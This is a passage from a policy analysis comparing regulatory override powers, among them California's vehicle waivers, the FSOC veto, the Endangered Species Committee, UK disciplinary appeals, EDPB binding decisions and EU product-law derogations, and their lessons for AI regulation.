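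Under an ordinary floor, such as the federal air-quality standards, a state can set stricter rules without permission. Opponents can stop it only by changing the statute, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. Bills to abolish California's waiver authority have repeatedly failed, but Congress overturned the three waivers by simple majorities. Likewise, in bills that would preserve stricter state laws on AI, a right written into the statute would be harder to remove than an exemption that an agency grants.

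The waiver guaranteed carmakers that they would face no more than two standards, which a plain floor would not have done. Congress could have kept that guarantee and still made California's position more secure, for example by exempting the state directly and leaving objectors to prove in court that a standard failed the statutory tests. That security would also matter to manufacturers, because they choose engines and factories years before the cars go on sale. Advanced Clean Cars II set requirements out to 2035, but it depended on a permission that Congress cancelled within months. A company that expects the permission to disappear has good reason to delay investing, even while the stricter rule is still in force.

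## Override powers that can only loosen or only tighten a decision

By statute, an EPA waiver can only let California require more of carmakers overall, whereas OIRA can push for a draft rule to be stricter or looser. Lawmakers could easily design an override if fixing its direction by law also determined its effect on safety.

Two US bodies can only loosen protections. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can cancel a consumer finance rule but cannot order a stricter one, and the Endangered Species Committee can only grant exemptions from species protection. The UK's Professional Standards Authority, by contrast, can ask a court to overturn a disciplinary decision for being too lenient, but not for being too harsh.

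### The veto over consumer finance rules

The Council's ten voting members are the heads of nine federal financial agencies and an independent insurance expert. The Treasury secretary chairs the Council, and the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is also a member. Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Council may set aside all or part of a Bureau rule only if the rule would put the safety of the banking system or the stability of the financial system at risk, so it cannot set aside a rule just because it costs lenders money.

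The procedure is also demanding:

- An agency on the Council must first try in good faith to resolve its concerns with the Bureau. It then has 10 days from the rule's publication to file a petition.
- A member may vote against the rule only if that member's own agency has officially determined that the rule creates the risk.
- Two-thirds of the serving members must agree, which means seven of ten when every seat is filled. If the Bureau's director defends the rule, opponents need seven of the other nine.
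- The petition lapses unless the Council decides within 45 days, or within 90 if it suspends the rule in the meantime.

The Council cannot rewrite the rule, and the Bureau remains free to issue another. The Council can only recommend stricter regulation to agencies. It had used its formal power to make such recommendations once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

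The Council has never set aside a Bureau rule. It came closest in July 2017, when the Bureau finished a rule on arbitration clauses, the contract terms that send a customer's dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The rule barred banks and card companies from using these clauses to block class actions, in which many customers sue together over losses too small to justify separate lawsuits. Richard Cordray, the Bureau's director, was a Democrat appointed by Barack Obama. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the OCC under Donald Trump, told him that the rule might threaten the safety of the banking system and asked to see the Bureau's data. Cordray rejected the argument and published the rule.

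Noreika let the deadline pass without a petition. By then the House had voted to cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which Congress later used against California's waivers. The Senate followed in October by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie. Trump signed the resolution on November 1, so customers lost the protection even though the Council had not used its override power. Unlike the Council, Congress did not have to show a danger to the financial system, and its resolution kept the Bureau from reissuing a similar rule.

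An unused veto can still influence an agency that fears it. The Bureau may have softened other drafts after private talks with bank regulators, since the law requires such talks before any petition. In the one open confrontation, though, the Bureau did not withdraw or even delay the rule in response to the threat. The legal test was as much an obstacle for Noreika as the number of votes, because class actions can be expensive for a particular lender, but it is hard to argue that they endanger the whole banking system.

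The veto has probably become less important since then. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss the Bureau's director at will, so a president who dislikes a rule no longer needs seven votes on the Council to stop it. Even some opponents of strict financial regulation saw little need for the veto. In 2017 the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, a broad deregulatory bill that would have abolished the veto, but the bill did not become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)*.

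### Exemptions from species protection

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies from taking actions likely to jeopardise a listed species' survival. An agency planning a risky project consults government biologists, who write a "biological opinion" and may propose a less harmful alternative. In 1978 the Supreme Court enforced the ban against Tennessee's nearly finished Tellico Dam, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded that year by creating a committee that could grant exemptions.

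The Endangered Species Committee has seven members: the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and a representative of the affected state. Ordinarily, at least five must agree that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of options that would spare the species, and that it matters to the region or the nation. They must also order measures to limit the damage.

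In its first decisions, in January 1979, the Committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its members thought the dam was not worth even the cost of finishing it. On the same day they exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened whooping crane habitat downstream. The exemption required the dam's developers to keep to a settlement that limited their water use and committed them to paying $7.5 million towards protecting the cranes. Congress exempted Tellico later that year through an amendment to a spending bill.

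The next exemption came in 1992 and covered 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The vote was five to two, the narrowest the law allowed. The following year, a federal appeals court ruled that private White House lobbying of committee members would be illegal and ordered an inquiry into whether it had happened. The Clinton administration then withdrew the request. In nearly half a century, the ordinary procedure had produced two exemptions, one with substantial protection attached and this one, which the government abandoned.

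The third, which TIME (2026) reported on March 31, was far broader. It rested on section 7(j) of the act, which had never been used before and says the Committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth made that finding on March 13, 2026, for all oil and gas exploration, development and production under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf of Mexico. The Committee approved the exemption unanimously at a 15-minute meeting, according to the trade magazine WorkBoat. E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* reported that members said they had no discretion to vote otherwise. In its order, the Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that neither the usual tests nor the duty to order protective measures applied after a national security finding.

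Hegseth argued that environmental groups might persuade a court to strike down the biological opinions that made drilling lawful, which would halt production. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* notes that he acknowledged that no halt was under way and wanted to remove the threat before it materialised. The war with Iran had already disrupted oil supplies. Opponents reply that species law was not restricting production. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* states that the government had not denied any permits or rejected any development plans.

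The Rice's whale is the animal most at risk, with about 51 left. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that Gulf drilling would probably jeopardise the species, but it set out a way for companies to operate lawfully (Bloomberg Law, *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*, 2026). Under the exemption, federal agencies no longer have to avoid jeopardising the whale or consult biologists about covered activities. The exemption also lifts the act's ban on killing or harming listed animals.

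It is unclear how much protection the whale has lost in practice. The order states that existing precautions, including steps to keep ships from hitting whales, will continue. The Harvard programme doubts that anyone can enforce them under an act that no longer applies. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, expect them to become unenforceable if the exemption survives in court. But they also warn oil companies that the Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies, and that no comparable committee can grant a wholesale exemption from it. That act therefore still gives whales some legal protection, but it doesn't cover the Gulf's sea turtles and sturgeon, which aren't mammals.

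The exemption also ended a lawsuit that might have led to stricter protection. In August 2024 a federal judge struck down the previous biological opinion, partly because it underestimated the risk of oil spills. Environmental groups then challenged its 2025 replacement on similar grounds. On June 25, 2026, the court dismissed their case because the exemption had made it moot.

Challenges to the exemption itself are still undecided. By May there were eight, in trial and appeals courts. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed one of them on November 23 because only appeals courts may hear such cases. The judge did not decide whether the exemption was lawful. In Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Take Trump Administration’s ‘God Squad’ to Court*, a legal scholar says that ordinary compliance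 with the act could have produced the same result for the oil industry. If so, the exemption matters most as a precedent. NRDC, an environmental group that is suing, says Trump has directed the Committee to meet every quarter. An agency that expects an exemption has less reason to change its plans when the biologists object.

### Appeals against lenient disciplinary decisions

Ten regulators in the UK register about two million health professionals and social workers. When one of them faces a serious complaint, a panel decides whether they are fit to practise and what sanction to impose, from a caution to removal from the register. The practitioner can appeal against a harsh decision. Patients have no right to appeal against a lenient one, but the Professional Standards Authority can. The Privy Council and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint the seven non-executive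 members of the Authority's board, which also has one executive member.

The Professional Standards Authority may refer a panel's final decision to court if it considers the decision insufficient to protect the public, which includes protecting patients' safety, public confidence in the profession and proper professional standards. If the court finds that the panel was wrong or made a serious procedural error, it can replace the decision or send the case to a new panel. The Authority cannot win simply by disagreeing with a panel that heard the witnesses, as its *Appealing fitness to practise decisions* explains.

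That report and the Professional Standards Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) give the following figures for years ending in March.

| Year | Panel decisions received | Referred to court | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 2,137 | 19 | 0.9% |
| 2022/23 | 2,335 | 18 | 0.8% |
| 2023/24 | 2,385 | 30 | 1.3% |
| 2024/25 | 2,230 | 21 | 0.9% |
| 2025/26 | 2,213 | 35 | 1.6% |

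Of the 28 appeals that ended in 2024/25, the Authority won or settled 26. Seventeen of these led to a new sanction, set by a court or agreed in a settlement, including nine removals from the register. The remaining nine cases went back to a panel. The Authority lost one appeal and withdrew another after a later hearing struck the practitioner off. In 2025/26 it won or settled 21 of 24, lost one and withdrew two. Its success rate over the two years was about 90%, but it refers very few decisions and may leave a weak decision unchallenged if its lawyers put the chance of winning below 50%, so the rate doesn't mean that panels are usually too lenient.

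One appeal that succeeded in 2025 concerned a doctor and two vulnerable women who did not know each other. He had treated them on different days in different emergency departments. Both reported that he had spoken in a "hypnotic" manner and asked them to undress, and one also alleged sexual touching. The panel considered each woman's evidence separately and found the charges not proved. The Authority argued that the panel had misunderstood the test for when one complainant's evidence can support another's. Two strangers who independently describe the same unusual behaviour may be more credible together than either is alone. The High Court agreed, quashed the decision and ordered a new panel to consider the case. The ruling set out how panels should handle such evidence in future, but did not establish that the doctor was guilty.

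Courts also limit how far the Authority can get a sanction increased. In *GMC v Gilbert* (2026), the Authority and the doctors' regulator both wanted a consultant struck off after a tribunal suspended him for eight months. A High Court judge found two further allegations proved but only lengthened the suspension to 12 months, and the Court of Appeal refused to go further, according to Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority update* (2026).

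The Authority's influence extends beyond the cases it takes to court. In 2024/25 it sent regulators comments on 150 decisions, most of which it did not appeal. After it joined an appeal over a doctor who had sexually harassed seven colleagues, the doctor's regulator changed its guidance on sexual motivation. Over two years, the Authority also brought four appeals because panels had paid too little attention to the fact that a separate government service had barred the practitioners from certain work. Some regulators issued new guidance, and in 2024/25 the Authority brought no appeals on this issue.

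Other mistakes persisted, such as panels' failure to apply guidance on sanctions, which featured in 8 of the 30 appeals the Authority brought in 2023/24 and 10 of the 21 it brought the next year. The Authority thought better panel decisions had helped reduce the number it needed to review in 2024/25, but referrals then rose to their highest level in the table. That rise may partly reflect closer scrutiny, since detailed case reviews went up from 70 to 93. The number of appeals alone is therefore weak evidence of whether panels are improving, and none of these figures measures harm to patients.

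The Authority looks only for leniency, which might encourage panels to punish too harshly. In 2024/25 it closed 621 cases without review because the panel had imposed or maintained one of the most severe outcomes, such as removal from the register. Practitioners' right of appeal is the main safeguard against excessive punishment, and a power that can only tighten decisions would be much harder to defend without it.

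### What direction leaves open

Whether a veto loosens protection depends on the rule it cancels. The Financial Stability Oversight Council may set aside any Bureau regulation that endangers the financial system, including one that relaxes an earlier regulation. If the Bureau weakened its detailed rules on checking whether mortgage borrowers can repay, and the Council set the change aside, the stricter version would presumably stay in force. Although the veto appears able only to loosen rules, it may be easier to use against a rule that loosens them, because after the foreclosures of 2008 it would be easier to argue that careless mortgage lending threatens banks than that class actions do.

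Voting thresholds are no better a guide when the statute provides a way around them. The Endangered Species Committee can only loosen protection, and its ordinary procedure requires five votes, a proportion close to the Council's two-thirds. In 1992 that procedure limited the Committee to exempting 13 timber sales. In 2026 a finding by one official outside the Committee led to an exemption for an entire industry across the Gulf. The politics had also changed, but the members said section 7(j) left them no choice.

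A similar clause in an AI law could have a wider effect. If it let one official exempt a general-purpose AI model from the law's safety requirements, the exemption would apply in every sector that uses the model. Any remaining protection would depend on other laws, just as the Marine Mammal Protection Act still covers the Rice's whale.

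## The European data protection board's power to overrule national regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) can in principle make a national regulator's decision tougher or more lenient, whereas the UK's Professional Standards Authority can only ask a court for a tougher disciplinary decision. In its disputes with the Irish regulator over WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, the EDPB took the stricter position each time.

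The Board's power comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018 and is enforced by national regulators. When a company serves people in several countries, the regulator in the country where it has its EU headquarters takes the lead. Meta, Google, TikTok, X and LinkedIn have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads for all of them. A German regulator that wants a heavier penalty for WhatsApp generally can't impose one itself. If nobody could overrule the DPC, a lenient Irish decision would settle the matter for users in 30 countries, the EU's 27 plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

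### How a dispute reaches the Board

The EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), which concerned WhatsApp, describes the steps under Articles 60 and 65 of the GDPR:

1. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators whose residents are affected.
2. Any of them may raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection.
3. If the lead regulator won't accept an objection, it refers the dispute to the Board, whose members are mainly the heads of the national regulators.
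4. The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and may take a second month over a complex case. If it still has no decision, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks.
5. The lead regulator must issue its final decision on the basis of the Board's, within another month.

The Board rules only on the points that valid objections raise. It doesn't investigate the company, and in these cases it told the DPC how to calculate a fine without fixing the amount. The test for a valid objection favours stricter protection, because the objector has to show that the draft decision puts people's rights at significant risk, which would be harder for a regulator that thinks a fine is too high.

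### WhatsApp's fine

The DPC opened an inquiry on December 10, 2018 into whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including people who had never used the app. If a user lets WhatsApp see their contacts, it processes the phone numbers of those who don't have an account. The DPC found that users had received 59% of the information the law requires and that non-users had received none.

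On December 24, 2020, the DPC sent the other regulators a draft with a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight objected: the German federal regulator, the regulator of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. No compromise satisfied them all, so the DPC referred the dispute to the Board in June 2021.

Much of the disagreement was about how to combine fines for several breaches. The DPC had worked out fines for three breaches and then kept only the one for the gravest. The Board ruled that all three must count, up to the legal maximum for the gravest type, which for a large company is 4% of worldwide annual revenue. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company would pay the same for several breaches as for one. If the three fines were €5 million, €10 million and €40 million (invented figures), WhatsApp would owe €40 million under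 the DPC's reading of the GDPR and as much as €55 million under the Board's.

The Board also told the DPC to consider the whole Facebook group's revenue when setting the fine, not just when checking it against the maximum. The German federal regulator had called the draft fine "hardly noticeable" for the group. The draft fine came to at most 11 cents for each of the 451 million people affected. WhatsApp considered it already excessive and argued that no regulator had produced evidence of harm to anyone.

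The Board added several breaches to the findings and cut WhatsApp's time to comply from six months to three. It also ruled that the codes WhatsApp created from non-users' numbers were still personal data, although the DPC had accepted that they were anonymous. But it turned down many objections. For example, it found that Hungary and Italy had not shown that WhatsApp broke the law deliberately, and it rejected a German request to widen the inquiry.

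The Data Protection Commission then raised the fine to €225 million, according to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. The new fine was four and a half times the top of its original range and came to about 50 cents per person.

### The Meta decisions of 2022 and 2023

The table compares the highest fine in each Irish draft with the final one.

| Case | Draft fine | Final fine | What else the Board changed |
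|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: information for users and non-users (2021) | €50 million | €225 million | More breaches; three months to comply instead of six |
| Instagram: children's data (2022) | €405 million | €405 million | One more breach |
| Facebook: personalised advertising (2022) | €36 million | €210 million | No legal basis for the advertising; three months to comply |
| Instagram: personalised advertising (2022) | €23 million | €180 million | No legal basis for the advertising; three months to comply |
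| Facebook: data transfers to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion | Order to deal with data already transferred |

The drafts add up to at most €514 million, and the final fines to €2.22 billion.

Instagram had made children's accounts public by default and displayed the email addresses or phone numbers of children who used business accounts. The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2022) reported that the Board rejected many objections to its draft but made it add a breach, for which the DPC imposed a €20 million fine. The total stayed at €405 million, so the other breaches must have accounted for €385 million, less than the draft's upper figure. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, worried in its *Remarks on €405 million fine imposed on Instagram* that the extra fine existed "in name only". However, the draft's range started at €202 million, so the DPC might have chosen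 a lower figure without the Board.

In the advertising cases, the Board reversed the DPC on the main legal question. Meta claimed it needed users' data to fulfil its contract with them, and the DPC had accepted this. Regulators from ten countries objected. According to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), the Board found that personalised advertising was not a core part of either service, so the contract could not justify it.

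The largest fine followed a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that personal data sent to the United States lacked adequate protection. Facebook kept sending it, using standard contracts and some extra safeguards. In July 2022 the DPC proposed to suspend the transfers but not to fine the company. The Data Protection Commission (2023) said all 47 other regulators accepted the suspension, but four also wanted a fine, and two of those wanted an order covering data already transferred. The DPC thought anything beyond suspension would be disproportionate. The Board disagreed and required a fine with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023).

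### Why the Board asked for more

Ireland gets jobs and tax revenue from the companies it supervises, but most of their European users live in other countries, so most of the harm from weak supervision would fall outside Ireland. The regulators who object to Ireland's draft decisions are responsible for those users, and their own countries have little to lose if Meta invests less in Dublin.

These decisions don't prove that the DPC was lenient with Meta to benefit Ireland. The Irish treasury receives the fines, so Ireland also stood to gain from larger ones. The DPC gave legal reasons for its drafts, and the regulators had no agreed reading of the rule on multiple breaches before the Board supplied one. The DPC also has to defend its decisions in the Irish courts, which the objecting regulators don't. When Italy wanted it to give more weight to an earlier Dutch investigation of WhatsApp,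 the DPC answered that this would make its decision riskier to defend on appeal. Its 2025 budget was €29 million, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A cautious regulator with that budget might propose modest fines even if it had no interest in protecting local employers.

Reviewers who bear none of the cost could also demand too much, much as Californian regulators can impose costs on car buyers in Texas. The voting rule partly protects against this. Four regulators were enough to start the dispute over Facebook's transfers, but they needed support from most of the others to win it.

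The Board's rulings may also have changed later Irish drafts. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of user data to China, and the other regulators agreed without a referral to the Board. Three years earlier, the DPC had proposed no fine for Facebook's transfers. The two cases differ in other ways, but the Board had overruled the DPC on the Facebook fine, which gave the DPC good reason to propose one for TikTok.

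### Whether higher fines protected people better

By January 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines it had imposed since 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The newspaper's yearly figures show that none of the five fines in the table had been paid. The DPC explains on its list of fines that, under Irish law, a fine isn't due until a court confirms it, and the DPC can't collect it during an appeal.

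The one large sum the DPC collected, €17 million from its 2022 fines, matches a penalty it imposed on Meta that year over a series of data breaches. Two regulators objected in that case but reached agreement with the DPC without the Board, according to IAPP's *Irish DPC fines Meta 17M euros over 2018 data breaches*. An unpaid fine can still influence a company that expects to lose its appeal, but it is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests.

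Orders to change conduct matter more to users, and here the record is mixed:

- WhatsApp published a fuller privacy policy for Europe in November 2021. People learned more about what it did with their data, though it kept doing the same things.
- Instagram's treatment of children's accounts had already changed because of the Irish inquiry, as the EDPB (2022) acknowledged. The Board's intervention came too late to take credit for that.
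- Meta responded to the advertising decisions by claiming a different legal basis, its "legitimate interests". In October 2023 the Board used an urgent procedure to have the DPC ban that too, and Meta began asking users to consent or pay for a version without advertising.
- Facebook never had to stop sending data to the United States. In July 2023, before the deadlines in the DPC's decision, the EU adopted a new legal basis for such transfers, which eased Meta's obligations, as ISW Legal's *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers* (2023) notes.

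The advertising cases are the best evidence that the Board's power improved protection, because the DPC would have let Meta's original justification stand. In the transfer case, the Irish draft already included the suspension, the measure that could have changed the most for users.

The Board adds some delay, but most of the waiting happens before it gets involved and after it finishes. The WhatsApp inquiry took two years to produce a draft. Objections and negotiations took another five months, and the Board's review took less than two months. More than four years later, the fine was still unpaid. Inquiries can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the Board. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the dating app Tinder in January 2020 and announced an €11 million fine on November 13, 2026.

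### What the EU courts have decided

A regulator that investigates narrowly can limit the Board's options. In the WhatsApp case, the Board could not decide whether the company was allowed to process non-users' numbers at all, because the Irish file contained too little evidence. The Board had the same problem in the advertising cases, where the DPC had not examined Meta's use of sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. This time it ordered a new investigation.

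The DPC went to court, arguing that the Board "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts" and could not send an independent authority on an "open-ended and speculative investigation", as the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m* reported. On January 29, 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* that the Board may require a lead regulator to widen its investigation. The ruling makes it harder for a lead regulator to avoid being overruled by leaving a subject out of its investigation. It did little for the people who had complained about Meta's advertising in 2018 and were still waiting.

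WhatsApp brought its own case against the Board. The General Court refused to hear it in December 2022 because it considered the Board's decision only a step towards the Irish one, which WhatsApp could challenge in Ireland. The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling on February 10, 2026. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) explains that the Board's decision directly affected WhatsApp because the DPC could not depart from it. The General Court must now decide whether the Board was right, including whether WhatsApp broke the rules in question.

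This is fairer to companies, which can now contest the decision that determined the outcome. It could also help with the backlog, since LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026) predicts that it will allow stalled appeals by Meta and TikTok to proceed. But WhatsApp is also challenging the DPC's final decision in the Irish courts, and a company that can bring both challenges may delay payment for longer.

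### AI models

Developers train general-purpose AI models on huge amounts of text, much of it about identifiable people, so the GDPR applies to these developers alongside the European Commission's powers under the AI Act. The GDPR's lead-regulator system covers only companies with an EU headquarters. OpenAI had none in March 2023, when Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT then went offline in Italy for about a month. If OpenAI had already been based in Dublin, the Italian regulator would normally have had to work through Ireland's regulator, the DPC.

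In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on European users' posts after complaints from the campaign group NOYB and talks with the DPC, as Kelly and O'Shea describe. The DPC then asked the Board for a common position, which it issued that December as Opinion 28/2024. The opinion covers three points:

- A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its developer has to show that anyone trying to extract people's data from it, or obtain the data through prompts, is very unlikely to succeed.
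- A developer may rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent, if it really needs the data and people's rights don't outweigh its reasons.
- If a developer trained a model unlawfully, that can make later uses of the model unlawful too, unless the model has become anonymous.

The last point could affect many companies, because other businesses build products on the same model. An opinion doesn't bind a regulator as an Article 65 decision does, but if the regulator ignores it, other regulators can ask the Board for a binding decision. The opinion didn't ban training on personal data or approve any particular model, so the lead regulator still has to judge each case.

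The DPC has done much of that work in talks with companies. Google agreed to delay and change its Gemini chatbot after consulting the DPC, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. Meta and LinkedIn had to explain their AI training better, use less data and protect under-18s, though the DPC has not declared either company's training lawful, as McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* points out. DPC deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference that AI made up a quarter of the regulator's contacts with the companies it supervises by May 2026, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI*.

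The DPC has also opened formal inquiries, including one into whether Google should have assessed the risks to people's data before developing its PaLM 2 model. Another, opened in April 2025, concerns X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. In February 2026 the DPC began a further inquiry into X over sexualised images of people, including children, that Grok had apparently generated. X then faced five large Irish inquiries at once, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

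The talks can protect people before a product reaches them, years sooner than a fine. They are also much harder for other regulators to challenge. The DPC works with its counterparts on AI, and they can press their views during that work. But a private agreement to change a chatbot produces no draft decision, so a regulator in Germany or Italy that finds the changes too weak has nothing to object to under Article 60. A formal inquiry leads to a draft, but if it takes as long as WhatsApp's, the company may have replaced the model before the Board sees the case.

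## EU product law and the AI Act: who may set stricter rules

Under the GDPR, national regulators can together overrule the one handling a case. Under EU product safety law, by contrast, a government that wants a stricter rule than the EU's common one for toys or machines usually needs the European Commission's permission, much as California needs the EPA's. The AI Act rests on the same treaty article as those product laws, so that article also limits what a member state can do about AI.

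Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods can cross borders freely. It requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in its proposals. A common product rule usually works as a ceiling, because a product that meets it may go on sale in every member state. Article 114 allows two main exceptions:

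- A state may keep a stricter rule it already has if it shows a major need, such as protecting health, public security, the environment or the working environment.
- A state may introduce a new stricter rule only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment. The problem must also be specific to that state and have arisen after the EU adopted its rule.

The Commission has six months to decide on a stricter national rule, and the rule is approved if the Commission misses that deadline. It can extend the deadline by up to six months if the case is complex and human health is not in danger. It must refuse a rule that discriminates arbitrarily, is a disguised way to protect local producers, or obstructs trade more than its purpose justifies. When it approves a rule, it must immediately consider whether to change the common rule, so one state's stricter standard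 can spread to the others. The state has to prove its case, whereas opponents bear the burden of proof for a California waiver.

### Germany's limits on metals in toys

In 2009 the EU adopted a new toy safety directive over Germany's opposition. The previous directive, from 1988, had limited how much of each metal a child could absorb from toys in a day, whatever the toys were made of. The new one set separate limits for three kinds of material, because children swallow different amounts of each. Germany asked to keep the 1988 limits for five metals.

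The table shows how many milligrams of metal each kilogram of toy material may release. The German figures come from a technical standard that converts the daily limits, according to *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013).

| Metal | Germany, any material | EU, dry or brittle | EU, liquid or sticky | EU, scraped off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
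| Lead | 90 | 13.5 | 3.4 | 160 |
| Arsenic | 25 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47 |
| Mercury | 60 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 94 |
| Antimony | 60 | 45 | 11.3 | 560 |
| Barium | 1,000 | 4,500 | 1,125 | 56,000 |

The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2012) on Germany's request shows how the EU calculated its limits. For barium, it started from a tolerable daily intake of 600 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Toys could contribute 10% of that, or 450 micrograms a day for a child weighing 7.5 kg. The EU assumed that a child might swallow 100 mg of brittle material a day, 400 mg of liquid or sticky material, or 8 mg of material scraped off a surface. Dividing 450 micrograms by these amounts gives a limit of 4,500 mg/kg for brittle material and about 56,000 mg/kg for scraped-off material. For especially toxic metals such as lead, toys could contribute only 5% of the tolerable intake.

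Whether the German or EU limits protect a child better depends on the material the child chews. At the lead limits, 8 mg of scraped-off paint would release about 0.7 micrograms of lead under the German rule and 1.3 under the EU rule. But 100 mg of brittle material would release 9 micrograms under the German rule and about 1.4 under the EU rule. Germany replied that a child might play with all three kinds of material in one day, so a fair comparison should add the EU limits together. Barium was the only metal for which Germany's limit was stricter for every material.

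Sweden supported the request, while Poland considered the German limits an unacceptable obstacle to trade. The Czech Republic favoured better protection from chemicals but wanted the EU to provide it. Toy makers also warned of barriers to selling across borders.

On March 1, 2012, the Commission reached a different decision for different substances:

- Arsenic, antimony and mercury: refused. Germany itself expected no harm to health from the EU limits for antimony and mercury. For arsenic it cited a 2009 study by the EU's food safety agency, but the Commission's scientific advisers saw no need for a lower limit.
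- Lead: approved temporarily. Research published in 2010 had found no safe threshold, and the Commission accepted that the EU limits no longer protected children well enough.
- Barium: approved temporarily, because the World Health Organization had calculated a considerably lower tolerable intake.
- Nitrosamines, chemicals found in some rubber that can cause cancer: approved without a time limit. The EU had based its limits on balloons, which it assumed children handle for five hours a year. Germany pointed out that children under three put things in their mouths for about three hours a day.

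The decision also contains evidence about which standard manufacturers followed in practice. Germany's limits on nitrosamines and the substances that form them were five to ten times stricter than the EU's, and had applied since 2008. As far as the Commission knew, manufacturers had made all their toys to the German limits rather than designing separate toys for Germany. It expected them to do the same for lead and barium. If the Commission was right, Germany's rules also protected children in Poland, whose government opposed those rules. However, the Commission cited no survey of toys on sale.

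Germany sued over the five metals, and a judge let it keep all five limits while the case continued. In May 2014 the court upheld the Commission's refusal for arsenic, antimony and mercury. The General Court of the European Union's *Hotărârea în cauza T-198/12 Germania/Comisia* (2014) explains that the German limits were much looser for brittle and liquid materials, which a child can reach more easily than scraped-off material. But the court annulled the time limit on the Commission's approval for lead, which ended on July 21, 2013 at the latest. The 1988 limits already applied throughout the EU until July 20, so the approval gave Germany at most one extra day. The claim about barium had lapsed because the Commission had since changed the EU limits.

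Germany appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-360/14 P Germany v Commission* (2015) confirms that a state may assess a health risk differently from the EU without new scientific evidence, but must prove that its own rule protects people better. In *Same Rules Required for German Market Says ECJ*, Toy Industries of Europe, the industry's main association, welcomed the judgment as confirmation that the directive guarantees toy safety. That overstates the result, since the Commission had conceded that the lead limits were too weak.

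In 2017 the EU cut those lead limits to 2, 0.5 and 23 mg/kg, well below Germany's old limit for every material. Germany's challenge was probably not the main cause, because the Commission had begun revising the limits before it decided on the German request. The new limits came five years after the Commission had accepted that the existing ones were inadequate, which is the kind of delay that critics of ceilings warn about. In the meantime, Germany's exception reduced the risk from scraped-off paint, perhaps in other countries too.

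A new EU toy regulation will largely apply from August 2030, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). ChemRadar's *EU Releases New Toy Safety Regulation, Upgrading Controls on Multiple Chemicals* gives the regulation's lead limit as 2 mg/kg. In a statement published by the European Parliament (2025), the Commission promised to ask the EU's chemicals agency to reassess nitrosamines, lead and mercury in toys.

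### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state. Its preamble explains that it prevents governments from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act itself allows them to. A state could not, for example, demand an extra safety licence for recruitment software that already meets the Act's requirements. But member states keep several powers:

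- They may pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition by the police.
- They may give workers more protection when employers use AI.
- They decide on military and national security uses, which the Act does not cover.
- They can still prosecute crimes that people commit with AI.

A government that wants to go further has to rely on Article 114, whose exception for new rules fits AI badly. The exception covers only the environment and the working environment, and the government must show that the problem is specific to its country. Most risks from AI are much the same across the EU, so a government worried that a model could help people make weapons would struggle to meet that test. The exception for existing rules covers more subjects, but few states had AI laws to keep when the EU adopted the Act.

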